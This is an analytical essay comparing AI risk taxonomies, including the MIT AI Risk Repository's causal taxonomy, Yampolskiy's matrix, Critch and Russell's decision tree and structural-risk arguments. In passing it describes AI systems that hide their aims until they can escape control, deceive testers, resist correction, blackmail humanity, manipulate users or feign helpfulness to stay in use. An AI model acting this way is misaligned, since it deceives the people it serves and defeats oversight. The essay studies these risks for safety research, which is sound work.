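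Some documents sort risks by how, when or why they arise, and others by the kind of harm, such as discrimination or fraud. The two approaches are hard to merge because a false diagnosis is the same harm whether a saboteur or a careless programmer caused it. The team therefore built two taxonomies. The Domain Taxonomy divides harms into seven areas, which are subdivided into 24 narrower ones. The team developed the Causal Taxonomy from Yampolskiy's matrix.

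Slattery and colleagues say they started with the matrix because other researchers often cited it, it was simple and comprehensive, and it defined its categories well enough. Its simplicity is the most convincing reason, because coders had to apply the scheme to hundreds of short descriptions. The citations are weaker evidence of quality. The team counted 116, the fifth-highest total among the documents it had found, but in November 2025 it counted 138 and the paper ranked seventeenth. Of the twenty most cited documents, the paper was also the oldest and had the fewest citations per year.

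The other two reasons need qualifying. Yampolskiy does not define deployment, so the team decided it meant use by end users rather than by developers alone. His paper is comprehensive only about causes. By the team's count, it covers four of the 24 narrower kinds of harm, compared with a median of eight.

The team revised the matrix using best-fit framework synthesis, a method from health research. Researchers choose an existing classification that roughly suits their purpose and use it to sort a sample of cases. They look for patterns among the cases that don't fit and change the categories to include them. They repeat this with new samples until the categories stop changing.

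Starting with an existing classification is quicker than grouping every case from scratch, but that classification influences the result. Slattery and colleagues call it a "lens". Researchers who start with a matrix that gives each danger one cause and one time are likely to keep that assumption and are less likely to look for combinations.

### From four columns to three questions

The team's first working version separated two questions that the matrix's columns combine, who or what caused a danger and whether anyone intended it. Coders recorded each risk's cause as internal, external, both or unclear; its intent as intentional, unintentional, both, environmental or unclear; and its timing as before deployment, after deployment, both or unclear. This made 80 possible combinations, compared with the matrix's eight cells.

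The team's translation of Yampolskiy's "independently" column was doubtful. They treated everything in it as internal and unintentional, so an AI that hid its aims until it could escape control would have counted as an unintentional risk, even though Yampolskiy describes such an AI as pretending to be benign.

Three of the authors tried this version on a sample of risks. They found "cause" too broad, because intent and timing also seemed to be part of what caused a risk. In practice they had been recording who acted, so they replaced "cause" with "actor", and "internal" and "external" with "AI" and "human". They moved "environmental" from the question about intent to the one about actors, because they had chosen it only when nobody acted, and every such risk could count as unintentional. They also changed "unclear" to "ambiguous", since coders could confuse "unclear" with "unintentional".

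The coders wanted to distinguish vague descriptions from those about something other than people, such as the aliens mentioned in one document. In the second round of revision, two authors found that most clearly described risks could be classified using only two possible answers to each question, so they kept those two and added "other". This left 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, but largely removed the distinction between vague descriptions and non-human causes.

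Four experts and potential users then reviewed the scheme. One objected that "actor" blurred the difference between AI agents and AI tools, since people can kill with guns but guns are not actors. The team changed the word to "entity". Another suggested recording probability and severity, which the team left for later. After two coders found the definitions of intent inadequate, the team redefined an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and an unintentional risk as an unexpected one.

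The table below follows each column of the matrix through these changes. The last column applies the final definitions to Yampolskiy's examples.

| Column in the matrix | First working version | Final taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **On purpose** | External, intentional | Human, intentional |
| **By mistake** | External, unintentional | Human, usually unintentional |
| **Environment** | External, environmental | Usually other, unintentional |
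| **Independently** | Internal, unintentional | AI, intentional or unintentional |

The new questions solve some of the matrix's problems. A system that conceals its aims can count as AI and intentional, and one that picks up swear words as AI and unintentional. Among risks of AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's, the coders classified 51 per cent as intentional on the AI's part and 6 per cent as unintentional. An AI that enforces a regime's laws no longer has to be classed as a "mistake", because its makers expected the result.

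But the definition of intent does not deal well with harm that people foresee but don't want. A company that builds a large data centre expects it to use a lot of electricity, though it would prefer to use less. The extra pollution is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so it should count as intentional. The coders classified only 10 per cent of environmental harms as intentional and 67 per cent as unintentional. They may have followed the ordinary meaning of "intentional", or the documents may have described the harm as unexpected.

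Much like the old "environment" column, the "other" answer for entity groups unrelated causes together. In the paper's main text, it covers interactions between people and AI, as well as descriptions that do not identify who or what was responsible. The supplementary notes extend it to causes that are neither human nor AI. The same class could therefore include a cosmic ray, a user's misunderstanding of a chatbot and an unclear sentence in a report.

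### What the percentages measure

The coders classified 1,480 of the 1,725 risks, or 86 per cent. Most of the rest were too vague or did not meet the team's definition of a risk. One entry, for example, read only "Governance - Regulation", with no explanation of how regulation was a risk.

| Question | First answer | Second answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entity** | Human: 38% | AI: 42% | 20% |
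| **Intent** | Intentional: 35% | Unintentional: 35% | 30% |
| **Timing** | Pre-deployment: 13% | Post-deployment: 62% | 25% |

Slattery and colleagues give the human share as 37 per cent in one passage and the "other" share for entity as 21 per cent in another. These small differences do not change the pattern.

The most common combination, at 18 per cent, is harm that people cause on purpose after deployment. Unintentional harm by a deployed AI comes next, at 14 per cent. AI that people make dangerous on purpose before deployment, which Yampolskiy considered the worst kind, accounts for only 2 per cent. About half of the coded risks have a definite answer to all three questions, and the rest are coded "other" on at least one. The taxonomy can accommodate so many risks partly because "other" is always an option.

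The percentages describe what people have written and don't measure how dangerous each risk is. Suppose one document lists 40 kinds of online fraud and another lists human extinction as a single entry. Fraud would make up 40 of the 41 risks, or 98 per cent, regardless of how likely or harmful either was. Documents that repeat each other also count separately. The 74 documents include three related papers by one group at DeepMind that share several nearly identical categories.

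The results also depend on wording, because the team coded each risk as its authors had presented it. One author might write that a hiring model discriminates against women, and another that its developers trained it on unrepresentative data. The coders would probably attribute the first risk to AI and the second to humans, though both authors could be describing the same failure. They attributed unfair discrimination to AI 71 per cent of the time and to humans 13 per cent, but developers may have been at fault more often than the second figure suggests.

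Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess likelihood or severity, and that the right amount of attention for each phase depends on evidence outside their review. Yet they suggest that regulators could address risks caused by humans with training requirements and risks caused by AI with technical standards. This advice relies on the categories more than the coding method justifies. If biased data causes an AI system to discriminate, for example, better training for developers might be the remedy even when the risk is described as caused by the AI.

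The small pre-deployment share is still a reason to check whether these risks are being neglected. Slattery and colleagues warn that focusing too much on deployed systems could lead people to miss threats that arise during development. The break-in at Hugging Face a few months later was such a threat, because OpenAI's research model was still in testing and had no end users. But 13 per cent may be enough, since one good description of a danger may be more useful than twenty repetitions of it.

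Slattery and colleagues point out that the division into phases is a simplification. Developers release a model, monitor it, retrain it and release it again, so a fault can arise after one deployment and before the next. The taxonomy also keeps some of the matrix's confusion between when a fault arises and when it does harm.

Slattery and colleagues also say they have not formally tested the taxonomy with independent users. One reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. Two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 records in a practice round, but they were choosing which documents to examine, not applying the taxonomy. Until somebody tests it, small differences such as the one between 42 and 38 per cent mean very little.

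### Critch and Russell's decision tree

The MIT team separated the questions in the matrix but kept the idea that each risk has one main source. Critch and Russell (2023) questioned that idea in *TASRA*. They called Yampolskiy's taxonomy useful but not exhaustive, because it assumes that a system's creators share one intention. Several AI systems with different purposes can together cause harm that none of their creators wanted, and the matrix has no suitable cell for such harm.

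Critch and Russell classify harm to whole societies, up to human extinction, by accountability. Their decision tree asks whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together, and whether they acted deliberately. They compare it to the fault trees that safety engineers use. If the branches at each point cover every possibility, the endpoints do too.

They also consider a taxonomy useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. Dividing risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would cover every risk, but nobody would learn anything from it. Their tree has six endpoints.

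| Type | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Diffusion of responsibility** | No single institution is mainly responsible. | Trading algorithms from several firms set off a market crash. |
| **2. Bigger than expected** | The technology has a much larger effect than its makers planned. | A company creates hate speech to test a filter, and the text leaks. |
| **3. Worse than expected** | A large, well-meant project does harm. | An email assistant learns that making users anxious gets its suggestions accepted. |
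| **4. Wilful indifference** | The makers do not care enough about the harm to stop. | A profitable company ignores employees' warnings. |
| **5. Criminal weaponisation** | Criminals use or alter the technology to do harm. | A delivery drone carries explosives. |
| **6. State weaponisation** | States use the technology as a weapon. | An army uses AI in war. |

The first type is the clearest addition to the matrix. In one of Critch and Russell's illustrations, companies buy software that helps managers and gradually let it run the business. Firms that keep human staff cannot match their rivals' prices, so almost all of them automate or close. Automated companies in construction, freight, manufacturing and other industries then supply one another and no longer need anything from outside. These companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, but people have come to depend on them and cannot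 agree on when to shut them down.

No single company has to intend this, and one that refused to automate would go out of business. Turchin and Denkenberger had described a similar economy in 2018. The scenario is speculative, since governments might notice shortages of water and farmland long before the end. A smaller but real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, which erased over $1 trillion of US share value within minutes before people reversed the damage. Scott and Yampolskiy had coded the same event as partly malicious, which shows that the coding depends heavily on which participants the coder considers.

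Types 2, 3 and 4 divide harm that the matrix would mostly put under "by mistake", and they call for different remedies. To prevent harm that is bigger than expected, Critch and Russell suggest making AI systems account for how many copies of them are running. A bot that sends one person to Central Park for lunch does no harm, but a million copies giving the same advice would fill the park. For harm that is worse than expected, they discuss systems that remain uncertain about what people want and learn this from how people behave. Indifferent companies need outside pressure, such as audits, industry standards and laws.

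The boundaries between types are less clear than the tree suggests. In a footnote, Critch and Russell say that Microsoft's chatbot Tay might be Type 3 or perhaps Type 5, just as it could fit either the "by mistake" or the "on purpose" column of the matrix. They also call Type 1 a hedge in case the other five types are not exhaustive, so it is partly an "other" class, though more informative than most.

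Unlike a fault tree, a decision tree leads each case to a single endpoint, but some cases fit more than one type. If criminals attack people with a system whose makers ignored warnings about that danger, both Type 4 and Type 5 apply. Because the types concern people's intentions, there is no separate type for an AI that turns against its makers. Critch and Russell discuss deception and self-preservation by AI under Type 3, as ways that a well-meant system can go wrong.

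### The structural objection

Critch and Russell's first type draws on an argument by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, they observed that analysts usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either a person misusing a system or a system malfunctioning. The obvious remedies are then to punish the person or improve the engineering. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that technology can also do harm by changing the incentives and choices that everyone faces, which they called the "structure" of a situation.

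Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, tightly connected timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which made a large war more likely. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but either way, the example illustrates how a technology could contribute to a disaster without an accident or misuse.

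Zwetsloot and Dafoe also suggest recognising such causes by asking whether a different decision by one person would have greatly reduced the risk. If so, it makes sense to concentrate on that person. If someone else would probably have done the same thing, the incentives matter more. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what started the snow moving.

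AI could affect structure in this way by weakening nuclear deterrence. A state is less likely to suffer a nuclear attack if it can strike back, often from submarines that an enemy cannot find. If AI improved data analysis enough to make the submarines easier to track, each side might fear losing its weapons and feel pressure to act first in a crisis. A war could then begin without any AI system taking part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe claim only that AI would have raised the risk, not that such a war is likely.

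Structure can also affect AI, as in the fatal Uber crash of 2018. Scott and Yampolskiy write that the car's software dismissed a pedestrian as a false alarm. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the braking off because they feared a jerky ride would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

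The case for Turchin and Denkenberger's "rational" risk-taking depended on evidence about the company's motives, and this account strengthens it. The technical explanation still matters, because a braking system with fewer false alarms would have been easier to leave on. Better engineers might have reduced the danger, but regulation or legal liability would have changed the incentives for every company in the race.

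In the LessWrong discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant notes that an existential catastrophe could come from negligence, which lies between an accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replies that people do blame companies for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. He thinks "structural" sounds more as if nobody in particular did wrong. That is a reasonable worry, but a structural explanation can be true even when individuals are also responsible. In the Uber case, commercial pressure made the decision to switch off the brake more likely, but particular people still made it.

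The structural view also has no natural limit. Almost every accident has some background of competition, poor regulation or cost-cutting, so an analyst could call nearly all of them structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe partly avoid this problem by describing structure as a perspective that complements the other two. Because this perspective can apply to any case, it is difficult to turn into a separate class in a taxonomy. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, repeats most of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's points.

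### Room for structure in the earlier schemes

Yampolskiy's matrix had the least room for structural causes. None of the examples in its "environment" column concerns competition between companies. The matrix does not apply to the nuclear example, because no AI system in it becomes malicious or even malfunctions. This reflects the matrix's narrower scope as much as a fault in it. Yampolskiy wanted to explain how a system becomes dangerous, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe were also interested in how a well-behaved system can make the world more dangerous.

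Turchin and Denkenberger's article appeared nine months before Zwetsloot and Dafoe's and already included arms races, reckless companies and disasters that result from many reasonable choices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's criticism therefore applies to the usual division into misuse and accidents, but not to every scheme then in print. However, competition can also lead a programmer to make a mistake or a company to gamble, and Turchin and Denkenberger's rule of choosing one main contributor may hide its role.

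Barrett and Baum's fault tree could show such a chain of causes. An analyst could add commercial pressure as an event that raises the probability of several failures, such as poor testing and weak containment. The published tree starts with the creation of a self-improving AI and includes little about why people would rush to build one.

The MIT team listed two structural causes, "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure", among the harms in its Domain Taxonomy, although a race between companies is usually a cause of harm. In the Causal Taxonomy, coders had to attribute these risks to a person, an AI or "other", and they chose humans for 65 per cent of the risks from competition. That is true in the sense that people run companies, but it omits the competitive pressure that might lead anyone who replaced them to act the same way.

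Some later classifications, including the *International AI Safety Report*, have added a separate category for systemic risks. A 2025 framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, listed in the MIT AI Risk Repository, divides risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. A separate category makes systemic risks harder to overlook, but it can also lead readers to assume that accidents and misuse have no structural causes.

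### Smaller reuses

An early reuse of the matrix, on a subject unrelated to superintelligence, appears in *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (Otjacques, 2017), a paper for a business-ethics programme at the Louvain School of Management in Belgium. Otjacques considered whether companies should report publicly on the decisions they leave to algorithms, and reproduced the matrix to discuss the risks of machine learning. Shareholders and customers could use such a report to ask where a company's risks came from, though the matrix does not measure how large those risks are.

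Two schemes can ask similar questions without one having influenced the other. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, which the MIT AI Risk Repository added in December 2025, describes risks by seven attributes, including intent and the entity involved. Anyone investigating a harmful event would probably ask who did it and whether they meant to, so Chin, the paper's author, could easily have reached these questions without the matrix.

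The influence is clearer in *ASTRA*, an Indian framework by Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026). They say they based their terms partly on the MIT repository, and they use its three causal questions in a database of AI risks for India, beginning with education and lending. They consider existing classifications too Western and commercial, and include risks such as a credit model that learns caste bias from old lending records.

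Aggarwal and colleagues improve on the MIT taxonomy mainly by dividing timing into development, deployment and usage. This separates a bad decision about where to introduce a system from a bad decision by someone using it. A farming assistant might work well in tests, fail when it is introduced in villages with poor internet access, and do further harm because field workers follow its advice without checking it. The MIT taxonomy would class the last two problems together as post-deployment.

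Their version of the entity question is less satisfactory. They attribute design flaws to the AI system and deliberate harm to the end user, which leaves no obvious place for a developer who chose biased data. A government agency that wanted to know whom to hold responsible for the credit model would learn only that the AI was at fault.

Aggarwal and colleagues also narrow the subject by counting something as an AI safety risk only if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. This includes malicious deepfakes, because better safeguards might stop a user from making them, but excludes autonomous weapons that kill as intended, and with them much of what Yampolskiy considered the worst kind of danger. They set aside broad social risks, including disruption to the labour market, for the same reason. Yet their published list still includes unemployment, the concentration of power and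 governance failure, which a new version of the AI would be unlikely to fix.

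## What the academic schemes added to community writing

Readers of LessWrong and the SL4 mailing list were already familiar with many of the dangers in the mid-2010s classifications. The references in the academic papers show where their authors openly borrowed, but references are imperfect evidence of originality, because writers don't cite everything they have read and an uncited example may be common knowledge rather than the author's own idea.

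### Sources for the eight cells

Yampolskiy wrote or co-wrote 11 of the 46 references he lists, and another 12 are by Turchin, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Omohundro, Goertzel or researchers at MIRI. The remaining 23 include news stories, philosophy, research on speech and emotion in computers, and an appeal to ban autonomous weapons. The table gives the main examples in each cell and the sources he cites for them.

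| Cell | Examples with a cited source | Examples without one |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | AI viruses, from his own 2012 paper on confining AI; autonomous weapons, from scientists who wanted to ban them; a bot that bought drugs, from a news story | Sabotage by insiders; hackers who alter unfinished code; unsafe training data |
| **b** | Infection by a computer virus, from a 2015 article in a military journal; an unsafe AI held in a laboratory, from his 2012 paper | Lies and illegal orders; a flipped sign in the fitness function; blackmail of the AI |
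| **c** | Unwanted drives, from the Future of Life Institute's research priorities; emotional machines, from research on affective computing; resistance to correction, from Yudkowsky, MIRI and Bostrom | A copied human brain; an AI that enforces one group's laws |
| **d** | Misheard speech, from a paper on computer interfaces; a question-answering AI that seeks computing power, from Omohundro; needless infrastructure, from Turchin's map | Mind-reading interfaces; foolish orders; legal loopholes |
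| **e** | Programs in alien signals, from a 2004 conference paper and a LessWrong post by Turchin; a search through possible minds, from his own work | Copied animal brains; DNA run as computer code |
| **f** | Cosmic rays, from *New Scientist* | A single bit that makes a system friendly |
| **g** | A growing need for resources, from Turchin's map | Self-awareness and independence |
| **h** | Wireheading, from his own work; Watson's swearing, from a news story; conflict between an AI's parts, from Turchin's map; the treacherous turn, from Bostrom | An AI that steals from the rich; friendliness discarded as a bias |

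Yampolskiy cites Turchin's 2015 map of AI failures on LessWrong six times, more than any other work. He cites it in the abstract as earlier work, four times for examples in cells d, g and h, and in the conclusion for the danger of wars between AIs. He also cites the IEET copy of the map and Turchin's post on alien signals once each.

Turchin had taken most of the map's ideas from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and two blogs, so some of the ideas in the matrix are third-hand. For example, Yampolskiy credits Turchin with the idea of an AI that builds excessive infrastructure for a trivial goal, which closely resembles the "infrastructure profusion" that Bostrom had described a year earlier.

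Yampolskiy does not cite Yudkowsky's chapter, although he knew it well, since his survey with Sotala had relied on it. His reference for recursive self-improvement leads to a paper on computers that lie and conceal, which is probably a numbering mistake. The reference list alone understates how much cell g draws on Good and Yudkowsky.

Cells a and b, for deliberate harm, draw much less on community writing. The only community work Yampolskiy cites in either cell is a MIRI research agenda, and he cites it for the accidental problems he contrasts with malice. His examples of insiders, hackers and blackmailers have no references. These are ordinary concerns in computer security, so he may not have thought they needed any.

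### Older classifications of software faults

Computer security researchers had been asking similar questions about ordinary programs for two decades. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) classified software flaws and documented 50 real ones. According to *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, a later taxonomy of software security errors, it considered how and when each flaw entered the system and where in the system it appeared.

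The first two of Landwehr and colleagues' perspectives are close to the matrix's columns and rows. They divided flaws into intentional and inadvertent ones, and time into development, maintenance and operation. If a programmer hides a secret password in a bank's login software, the flaw is intentional, dates from development and is located in the login component. Yampolskiy would put the same act in cell a if the software were an AI system. He doesn't cite Landwehr and colleagues, so he may have reached the questions independently or absorbed them from his training as a computer scientist. His claim to have made the first systematic classification is therefore plausible only for AI.

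Landwehr and colleagues also divided intentional flaws into malicious and non-malicious ones. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* describes malicious flaws as deliberately inserted and non-malicious ones as unintended but direct results of design features. For example, a company might deliberately let its support staff reset any customer's password. The feature is useful, but a thief who steals one employee's account can use it too. The matrix has no category for this kind of non-malicious flaw. In 2019, Scott and Yampolskiy similarly separated intentional failures from malicious ones.

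An objection to the 1994 taxonomy also applies to the matrix. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* reports an argument by a researcher named Howard that the flaw is the defect that let a virus into a system, not the virus itself. Yampolskiy lists an AI that catches a computer virus in cell b, but the weakness it exploited might be a programming error from before deployment, which belongs in cell c. Removing the virus without correcting that error would leave the system open to other viruses.

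Reliability engineers had a third set of concepts that could have helped. *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (2015) summarises a scheme Laprie developed in the 1990s, which classifies faults from five viewpoints, including when they arise and whether they originate inside or outside the system. An internal fault is dormant until something activates it, and active once it produces an error.

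This distinction would have cleared up much of the confusion about timing in the AI schemes. In the hospital example, the developers create a fault before deployment by neglecting breathing problems. The fault stays dormant until the system is used on a patient for whom the usual dose is too high. An investigator could record both dates instead of choosing one. The paperclip maximizer's goal is likewise a fault that stays dormant until the system becomes powerful.

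Laprie recognised that some combinations of categories cannot produce a fault, and ended up with 17 classes. Turchin and Denkenberger left 54 of their 80 cells empty without saying which combinations were impossible. Yampolskiy was right to ask about intent and timing, but both AI schemes would have been more precise had they drawn more on engineering.

### Risks that Turchin and Denkenberger called new or neglected

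Turchin and Denkenberger make several claims to novelty, some stronger than others. They call the "young AI" stage a new element and describe narrow-AI viruses, AI wars and late-stage halting as "underexplored". They call many other risks "orphaned", meaning that earlier authors had mentioned them but current discussion left them out, either because they were unfashionable or because groups of researchers were in conflict. An older mention of a risk does not refute a claim that it was neglected, although it matters how much the earlier authors had worked out.

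Yampolskiy wrote about an "Artificially Intelligent Virus" in 2012 and quoted the passage at the start of cell a in a later paper, which Turchin and Denkenberger cite. He was imagining malicious software with the abilities of a truly intelligent system, whereas their narrow-AI virus could appear long before general AI. They also borrowed the idea of a "multipandemic", several epidemics at once, from an article on biological weapons that they had written with another researcher.

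Turchin and Denkenberger's most useful point about these viruses is that alignment research would not stop them. They also list bioterrorists' use of narrow AI among their new or underexplored scenarios, but give it only a few sentences. In their example, a biohacker uses AI to work out which genomes would be most dangerous. This brief warning has held up better than many of the longer ones, since AI companies now add safeguards against biological misuse.

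**Young AI.** Turchin and Denkenberger's references lead to earlier accounts of every stage in this group. Yudkowsky wrote about a self-improving seed AI in 2001, a confined AI that tries to talk its way out in 2002, and an AI that escapes onto the internet in 2008. The treacherous turn comes from Bostrom. The idea that even a benevolent AI might blackmail humanity comes from a 2010 paper by Carl Shulman for the Singularity Institute, and the doomsday weapon it might use comes from Kahn.

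They add the argument that these stages form a single period in which an AI is especially dangerous because it is weak and short of time. They don't credit that argument to anyone else. It depends on doubtful assumptions about how close the competitors are, but it is more than a new name for old scenarios.

Yampolskiy had already warned that wars between AIs could be extremely dangerous, in a single sentence that cited Turchin's map. The idea was therefore at least three years old in 2018 and partly Turchin's own. Turchin and Denkenberger say others neglected it because they expected a hard takeoff. As evidence, they cite the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson, but Hanson argued against that expectation. They also cite research on how AIs could reach agreements, which is worth studying mainly because AIs might come into conflict.

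Their account of a war between two benevolent AIs looks more original. For that scenario, they cite only MIRI's work on how such AIs might cooperate, and no earlier description of such a war. Someone may still have thought of it before, but the scenario challenges the assumption that people would be safe once developers knew how to build a friendly AI.

Late-stage halting has the longest history of the four risks. Eurisko's problems with its own rules date from the early 1980s. In Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which Turchin mentioned in 2015, hostile AIs stop all visible activity about ten years after they appear. Turchin and Denkenberger cite a 2013 LessWrong post by Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the site, for the "philosophical landmines" that might stop an AI.

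Several of the landmines were existing problems in mathematics and philosophy. MIRI researchers had studied whether a self-improving AI could prove important facts about its own future versions, since there are limits to what a formal system can prove about itself. Bostrom had studied how to make moral choices in an infinite universe. If the universe already contains infinitely many happy people, making a million more happy leaves the total infinite, so an AI that tried to increase the total might conclude that nothing it did mattered. Turchin and Denkenberger mostly kept the content of these puzzles for designers and philosophers but presented them as ways a finished AI might fail.

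The journal article also left out part of this history. Its archived copy lists neither the hitthelimit blog nor the 2015 map among its references, so a reader who started with the article would have trouble learning that the idea developed through arguments between Turchin and a Russian-language blogger.

### The case that the schemes repackaged old ideas

One could reasonably see these papers as a small group's record of what its members had been telling one another for years. Yampolskiy thanks Baum, Barrett and Turchin for comments, and Turchin and Denkenberger thank Yampolskiy and Baum for "their interesting ideas". Denkenberger was affiliated with Baum and Barrett's institute. Yampolskiy edited the book that contains Turchin and Denkenberger's companion chapter on military AI, and had also written papers with Sotala, Baum and Barrett. If two schemes include the same danger, this is weak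 evidence that it is real, because their authors did not work independently.

The papers also contain little new evidence. Yampolskiy took his few real cases from the press, and Turchin and Denkenberger took their dates from an existing survey. Neither paper reports an experiment or a new set of incidents. Landwehr and colleagues, by comparison, documented 50 flaws in real programs.

That comparison is less damaging than it first appears, because all 50 flaws had already been described in print. Landwehr and colleagues justified their paper partly by the fact that the descriptions were scattered across many publications, and collecting and arranging old material can be worthwhile. The more serious difference is that a reader could check the flaws against real software, while most of the entries in the AI schemes described things that had never happened.

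The academic schemes also left out some of the reasoning behind the ideas they repackaged. Yampolskiy gives the treacherous turn one sentence and omits Bostrom's explanation of why an AI might behave well at first. Someone who knew the idea only from Yampolskiy's matrix would know that an AI might deceive its testers, but not what kind of AI would have a reason to.

### The case that they made a contribution

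The academic schemes' clearest contribution concerned deliberate harm. Yudkowsky had described two kinds of failure, both involving builders who meant well, and Sotala and Yampolskiy had mentioned weapons and political takeovers but set them aside. In the matrix, Yampolskiy gave malicious people two of the eight cells and put saboteurs beside careless programmers, so anyone who used the table had to consider both.

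Yampolskiy wrote about misuse fairly early. Burden and colleagues include it among the topics that became prominent in research on existential risk from AI after *Superintelligence*, citing a May 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, who worked on charitable grants for reducing such risks. Yampolskiy had posted his taxonomy six months before that essay. He was not the first to worry about dangerous people with powerful technology, since his own references include a well-known 2000 essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy.

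Dividing a system's history into stages before and after deployment was another useful addition, because it draws attention to the people and procedures at each stage, such as testers, maintenance staff and customers. Community writers had mostly asked what would happen once a very capable AI existed. Software engineers had long used the idea, and more precisely than Yampolskiy did, but the earlier AI groupings had no equivalent.

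Both schemes also include dangers that don't require superintelligence, whereas Bostrom's failure modes begin with a project to build a superintelligence. Yampolskiy included misheard commands and faulty memory, and nearly half of the examples in Turchin and Denkenberger's table concern narrow AI. According to Burden and colleagues, researchers later shifted some attention from "superintelligence" to "transformative AI", partly because they recognised that not every existential risk from AI requires superintelligence. The term "transformative AI" concerns a system's effects on the world rather than its level of intelligence.

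People in the community were questioning the standard story at the same time, so the academic authors deserve only part of the credit for this wider view. Turchin and Denkenberger cite 2016 blog posts in which Sotala discussed how an AI might gain a decisive advantage without a hard takeoff, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered advanced AI built from existing techniques. The community's posts probably reached other researchers sooner than a journal article could.

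Barrett and Baum's addition is the easiest to identify. They borrowed the fault tree from engineering, and it shows how causes combine, which a longer list of scenarios could not have done. The events in their tree came largely from Bostrom, Goertzel and other community sources.

The charge that the academic schemes repackaged community writing is mostly right about cells d to h of the matrix and about Turchin and Denkenberger's later stages. It is much weaker for deliberate harm and for the fault tree, where researchers brought in questions or methods from other fields. Turchin and Denkenberger's own contribution is mainly a few arguments, especially those about weak AIs and conflicts between benevolent AIs, rather than the number of risks they listed.

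### The advantages of a citable taxonomy

Yampolskiy's classification was published as a paper, which helped it reach people who might never have read LessWrong. When Slattery and colleagues collected classifications for the AI Risk Repository, they excluded book chapters, theses, commentaries, editorials and protocols because trial searches had suggested that these would add many records but few relevant ones. They chose a starting point for each of their taxonomies from the documents they had found, so Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter was ineligible regardless of its influence on the field.

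Yudkowsky's chapter would probably have failed to qualify on other grounds too. Slattery and colleagues wanted documents whose main purpose was to propose a structured classification of AI risks, and the chapter is a long argument in which the division between philosophical and technical failures is only one part.

Turchin's 2015 map is a fairer comparison, since it was a classification and not a book chapter. But Slattery and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers, none of which covers LessWrong. They could have found the map only through another document's references or a recommendation. Those routes supplied 22 of the first 43 documents, 13 through references and citations and nine through experts.

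Yampolskiy's paper may also have needed one of these routes. The database search required a term for AI, a word such as "taxonomy" or "framework", and one of "risk", "harm" or "hazard". His title and abstract contain none of those last three words, although a database could have added one as a keyword. Yudkowsky's title, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", includes AI and risk but no word for a classification.

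Documents did not need peer review to be included in the 2026 version. Its 74 documents comprise 25 peer-reviewed articles, 26 preprints, eight conference papers and 15 reports, so putting a paper on a preprint server could be enough to make it eligible. Yampolskiy had done that three months before his workshop. Only five of the 74 documents date from 2020 or earlier, so his paper also had little competition from others of its age.

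The labelled cells made Yampolskiy's scheme easy to apply to new cases. Slattery and colleagues illustrate cell b with a person who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain. The example stretches Yampolskiy's idea, because the model need not change, but it shows why a small table was useful to people who had to classify hundreds of risks he had not considered.

Yampolskiy's influence was limited, however. Slattery and colleagues started their taxonomy of harms with a 2022 classification of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues instead. They might also have asked similar questions about causes without Yampolskiy, because security researchers had been asking about intent and timing since at least 1994. Although the repository is good evidence that people used the matrix, it is weaker evidence that the matrix changed their conclusions.

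The community kept making its own lists. In 2019, a year after Turchin's article had described several dozen scenarios, Wei Dai, a well-informed contributor, still thought the community needed a list and posted "The Main Sources of AI Risk?" on LessWrong. Turchin pointed readers to his article in the discussion. Ideas were moving in both directions, since the article had cited Dai's earlier post on philosophical problems.

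Online lists have an advantage over journal articles because readers can help expand them. Turchin called his 2015 map a draft and hoped readers would improve it, because comments had nearly doubled the material in some of his other maps. He later estimated that people could imagine about 100 ways for AI to fail, and a growing list is better for gathering them. However, researchers who want to count or compare risks need categories that stay the same long enough for everyone to use them.

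### The schemes in a history of the field

Burden and colleagues trace research on existential risk from AI from Turing to the early 2020s. They discuss Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom at length, but none of their 82 notes cites Yampolskiy's taxonomy, Turchin and Denkenberger's article or Barrett and Baum's model. They had to be selective in a single chapter, but the omissions suggest that someone could write a detailed history of the field without treating these papers as turning points.

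Nine of the 82 notes cite posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion closely connected to LessWrong, so the omission doesn't reflect a preference for more formal publications. One of these posts is the source for an estimate that power-seeking AI has about a 5 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2070. Its academic form helped Yampolskiy's paper get into a systematic review, but researchers who already read the forums did not need a journal article to take an idea seriously.

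Burden and colleagues also describe a later classification of failures, which came from research on how AI systems learn. In an outer alignment failure, developers reward the wrong thing. An assistant trained to win its users' approval might learn to deceive them, because a convincing false answer can earn as much approval as a true one. In an inner alignment failure, the system learns a different goal from the one its training rewards. It might give helpful answers only to stay in use until it can pursue that goal.

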